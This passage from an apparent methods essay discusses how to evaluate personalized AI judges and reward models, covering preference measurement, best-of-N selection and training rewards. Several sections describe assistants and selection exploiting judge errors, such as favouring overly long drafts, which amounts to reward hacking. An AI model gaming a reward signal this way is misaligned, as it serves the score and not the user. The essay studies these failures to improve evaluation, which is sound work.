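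The three gaps can't be meaningfully added because they are in different units. A point of accuracy is one more correct prediction in a hundred, a point of endorsement is one more approval in a hundred, and a point of satisfaction is a small movement of a slider. Adding them gives the stated judge a lead of 5.7 points (9 + 0.7 − 4), but if the satisfaction scale ran from 1 to 7, the 0.7 gap would be 0.04, and the total would change even though users' opinions were the same.

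Dividing each gap by its standard deviation puts them all in the same units, but the developer still has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for more endorsement, and state that decision. Leaving satisfaction aside, the inferred judge is better if a point of endorsement is worth less than 4/9 of a point of accuracy, and the stated judge is better if it is worth more.

The controls from earlier sections could change how these results are interpreted. If the pooled baseline scores 70%, the inferred judge's personal gain is one point and the stated judge's is minus three. A researcher might also reverse some verdicts and find that users still approve 72% of the stated judge's reversed verdicts and 63% of the inferred judge's. Users would then approve real verdicts 11 points more often than reversed ones for both judges, so the stated judge's nine-point lead would come from users being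 more willing to approve whatever it presents.

### Asking again where the judges disagree

The researcher can also ask users to decide the disagreement pairs again, this time with no time limit. Users see each judge's reason for its verdict, in random order and without being told which judge gave it. Kirk and colleagues gave their systems new anonymous names for every topic, and doing the same for each pair would stop users from learning to trust "Judge A".

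The pairs should be a random sample of the disagreements. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prioritized pairs on which one judge was confident, and these may not resemble ordinary disagreements.

Suppose we have 60 pairs on which the two judges disagree, each from a different user. If the judges disagree on a fifth of all comparisons and the inferred judge is 4 percentage points more accurate overall, the users' original picks match the inferred judge's on 36 of the 60 pairs. Suppose also that on the second decision, users side with the stated judge on 34 pairs and with the inferred judge on 26.

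If the two judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time, so the result doesn't show that either judge is better. The split would have to reach 39 to 21 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the stated judge's true share were 34 in 60, the researcher would need about 440 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting its lead.

People change some of their picks whenever they choose again, so the inferred judge's drop from 36 pairs to 26 in this example may not mean that careful thought favours the stated judge. At the 68% repeat rate from the three-day retest, the 36 would fall to about 32 even if the reasons had no effect. The remaining drop of six pairs is about 1.7 standard errors, which could also be chance.

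### Whether the second decision deserves more weight

A second decision can correct a mistake. Marta may have picked the 40-word answer without noticing that it doesn't cover dried stains, and she can learn this from a judge's reason. She then decides with more information, which is a good argument for trusting her later choice.

But she may also side with whichever judge gives the more persuasive argument, so a judge with little information about her could win this test.

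There is little direct evidence on how people decide a second time. Thirteen of Peng and colleagues' participants returned to 106 pairs of screens that had split the group almost evenly. They saw their earlier choice, wrote a short reason and could change their mind, but kept 92.7% of their choices. In the three-day retest, people could not see their earlier answers and repeated only 68% of them. Tastes in screens may be firmer than tastes in text, but seeing and explaining an earlier choice probably also discouraged people from changing it. The researcher should therefore hide people's original choices when asking them to choose again.

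Two variations help to separate correction from persuasion. On some pairs, users decide again without seeing any reasons, which measures the effect of extra time alone. On others, they see arguments for each response from a model that has no information about them. If these generic arguments change as many decisions as the judges' reasons do, the judges' information about the user probably isn't what changes the user's mind.

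Both judges should also limit their reasons to facts that the user can check in the responses, such as "This answer doesn't cover dried stains." A reason like "You asked for short answers" identifies the stated judge even without a label, and reminds Marta to be consistent with her instruction.

Even then, the result describes what Marta prefers after reading two arguments. I would give it more weight for decisions she would study closely anyway, such as a reply to her landlord, and less for everyday questions she would never read about so carefully. It should appear beside her original picks, not replace them.

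### Matching the measure to the use

If the judge is used only to predict which response Marta will click on next, held-out accuracy is the right measure, with her earlier choices used for training and her later ones for testing. Her reasons for clicking don't matter for this purpose, so the inferred judge's advantage in predicting clicks is real.

A judge that acts for an absent user needs a different test, because some of its errors do much more harm than others. A judge that gets 98 lunch orders right and two replies to a landlord wrong is 98% accurate and may still be unacceptable. It also has to ask the user at the right times. Participants in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* preferred responses that left them in control, for example by asking before taking action.

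To test such a judge, the researcher can record the decisions it would have made without asking the user, have her decide the same cases privately, and then show her the judge's decisions. The user marks which she would accept, which she would have wanted to be asked about, and which she would have to undo. Her endorsement matters most here because the judge acts in her name, but the researcher should also check the consequences later.

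When a judge is used to select the best of many responses or to supply a reward for training, it has to score more extreme cases, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on those.

### The top of the judge's ranking

Let u be the share of possible drafts that the judge would score below a given draft. In best-of-N sampling, the judge's pick scores below that draft only if all N drafts do, which has probability uᴺ. For 16 drafts, u¹⁶ equals one half when u is about 0.958, so half of the judge's picks come from the top 4% of its ranking. For 64 drafts, half come from roughly the top 1%, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*.

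Suppose a judge overrates very long drafts, and these fill the top 4% of its ranking. Only about 8% of random pairs contain such a draft, so the fault can lower accuracy by at most 8 points. But when the judge chooses among 16 drafts, it picks one of these long drafts 48% of the time.

Whether extra drafts help or hurt depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues treat each score as true quality plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that a top score mostly reflects real quality, and adding drafts keeps helping. If very large errors are more common, the top score increasingly reflects error as drafts are added, until the judge's pick is no better than a random one.

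Such failures were rare in practice. The researchers tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, responses in the top eighth of the scores were correct less often than average. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as a measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting the number of drafts would help, so it still has some use. However, these reward models were general judges, not personalized ones, and the tasks had right answers.

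A judge that learns about one user from a few dozen choices may be more prone to shortcuts that raise the score without serving the user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that limited, narrow feedback increases this risk for personalized judges. Marta's crude inferred judge, for example, would always pick the longest of 16 drafts for her.

### Evidence from personalized judges

Recent studies of personalized judges support the concern, but few let users choose between the results. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested best-of-N sampling on nine datasets containing users' own writing, and scored each selected draft by how much its wording overlapped with the user's text. As the number of drafts grew, scores for the drafts picked by four general reward models mostly levelled off or fell, while scores for those picked by a small personalized model kept rising.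 Choosing drafts directly by overlap produced even higher scores, so the pools contained better-matching drafts that the general models missed.

However, the personalized model had an advantage because it learned from the same overlap score that the main test used. It still led on a second measure of overlap, but neither measure shows which draft the user would choose, and people may prefer a response they would not have written themselves.

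*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found almost no link between a judge's accuracy and the results when the judge steers an assistant's choice of words as it writes. In one test, where the assistant wrote titles for researchers' papers, a general judge trained on pooled data was 85.0% accurate and the personalized method LoRe was 65.6% accurate. With the largest assistant, the titles written using either judge scored 46.0 out of 100 for overlap with the researchers' own titles, compared with 45.5 without a judge.

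The general judge preferred the titles it had guided over the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. Developers therefore shouldn't let a judge grade responses that it helped select or produce.

This result may exaggerate the problem for best-of-N sampling. The wrong titles in the accuracy test came from similar papers, so a judge could score well by matching titles to abstracts, without any information about personal style. The judge also had to score unfinished text, whereas in best-of-N sampling it scores complete responses. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, which used complete responses, accuracy still correlated only weakly with the quality of the selected drafts, but the benchmark included just six judges.

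### Letting the user compare the picks

The most direct check is to have an assistant write 16 drafts for each of the user's requests and let each judge pick one. The user then compares the two picks, shown in random order without labels or reasons, and can call a tie. The researcher should also report how often both judges pick the same draft, since the user then has nothing to compare.

Suppose the judges pick the same draft for 45 of 100 requests, and the user prefers the inferred judge's pick in 33 of the other 55. Switching from the stated judge to the inferred one would improve 33 answers and worsen 22, a net gain of 11 in 100 requests. Even a gain of that size could be due to chance (p-value about 0.18).

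The same test should include picks by the pooled baseline and by a judge built for somebody else. Shenfeld and colleagues learned the preferences of 28 volunteers from 15 choices each, and the volunteers then preferred personalized answers to GPT-4o's ordinary answers 67% of the time (95% interval, 57% to 77%). This result is encouraging, but some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

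A study of AI images shows why another user's judge is a useful control. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), images tuned to a participant's own taste scored 1065 in a ranking based on participants' choices, and images tuned to other participants' tastes scored 1038. If these scores use the same scale as chess ratings, people would choose the image tuned to their own taste only about 54% of the time, and most of the appeal would have little to do with the individual.

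The researcher can also measure how far each judge's pick falls short of the user's favourite. Finding that favourite among 16 drafts takes 15 comparisons in a knockout tournament, though choosing the comparisons well may reduce that number. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), participants made up to ten comparisons to find a good response among 20, and the method's advantage in simulations also held with these participants.

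Peng and colleagues come closest to comparing stated and inferred preferences in this way. Twelve new users each made eight comparisons, which took two to three minutes. A judge then used these comparisons to select from newly generated screens. The users preferred the selected screens to ones that a model generated from their written preferences. This result favours inferred preferences, but the method also differed, because the inferred judge selected among several candidates while the written preferences guided generation. A fairer test would let a stated judge select from the same candidates.

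Comparing two picks side by side also resembles the task that trained the inferred judge, so this check may favour that judge somewhat, as held-out accuracy tends to. Having users try both responses before choosing would reduce this problem for practical questions, but Marta would need two stained jumpers to test two ways of removing a wine stain.

### When the judge supplies a training reward

Training exploits a judge's errors more than selection does, because the assistant can learn to produce responses that no ordinary sample would contain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward can therefore fail even if it is accurate on average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on other models' responses may also mislead, because in training the judge scores only what the current assistant writes.

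In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 general reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The study used a separate reward model in place of the true preferences, so no users judged the results.

Their theory helps explain the weak correlation. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but errors on responses that the assistant almost never writes have little effect. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, because the assistant might otherwise settle on it and stop improving.

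A developer who plans to train on a personalized judge should therefore train several assistants with each judge and have users compare their responses blind. A follow-up over weeks or months is also most worthwhile for this use, because a trained assistant affects every later conversation.

### What a study should report

Readers can interpret a comparison of judges only if they know how the researcher produced each number. A study should state:

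- Where the correct answers came from, such as quick clicks, careful second decisions, written statements or a list of needs, and whether either judge learned from the same kind of data.
- How well a pooled baseline did on the same comparisons. On the full PRISM test in Rezk and colleagues' study, a general judge scored 64.5% and the best of seven personalized judges 62.7%, so leaving out the general judge would have hidden the most important result.
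- The accuracy ceiling, given as a range, with the repeat rate and the number of people and comparisons behind it.
- The order of the questions, including whether users wrote their preferences before or after choosing, and whether they chose before seeing a verdict.
- The results of the controls, such as approval of reversed verdicts, approval of strangers' profiles and the performance of another user's judge.
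- How much time passed between building the judge and testing it, between a user's choice and her endorsement, and between first use and the last satisfaction survey, along with how many users left in the meantime.
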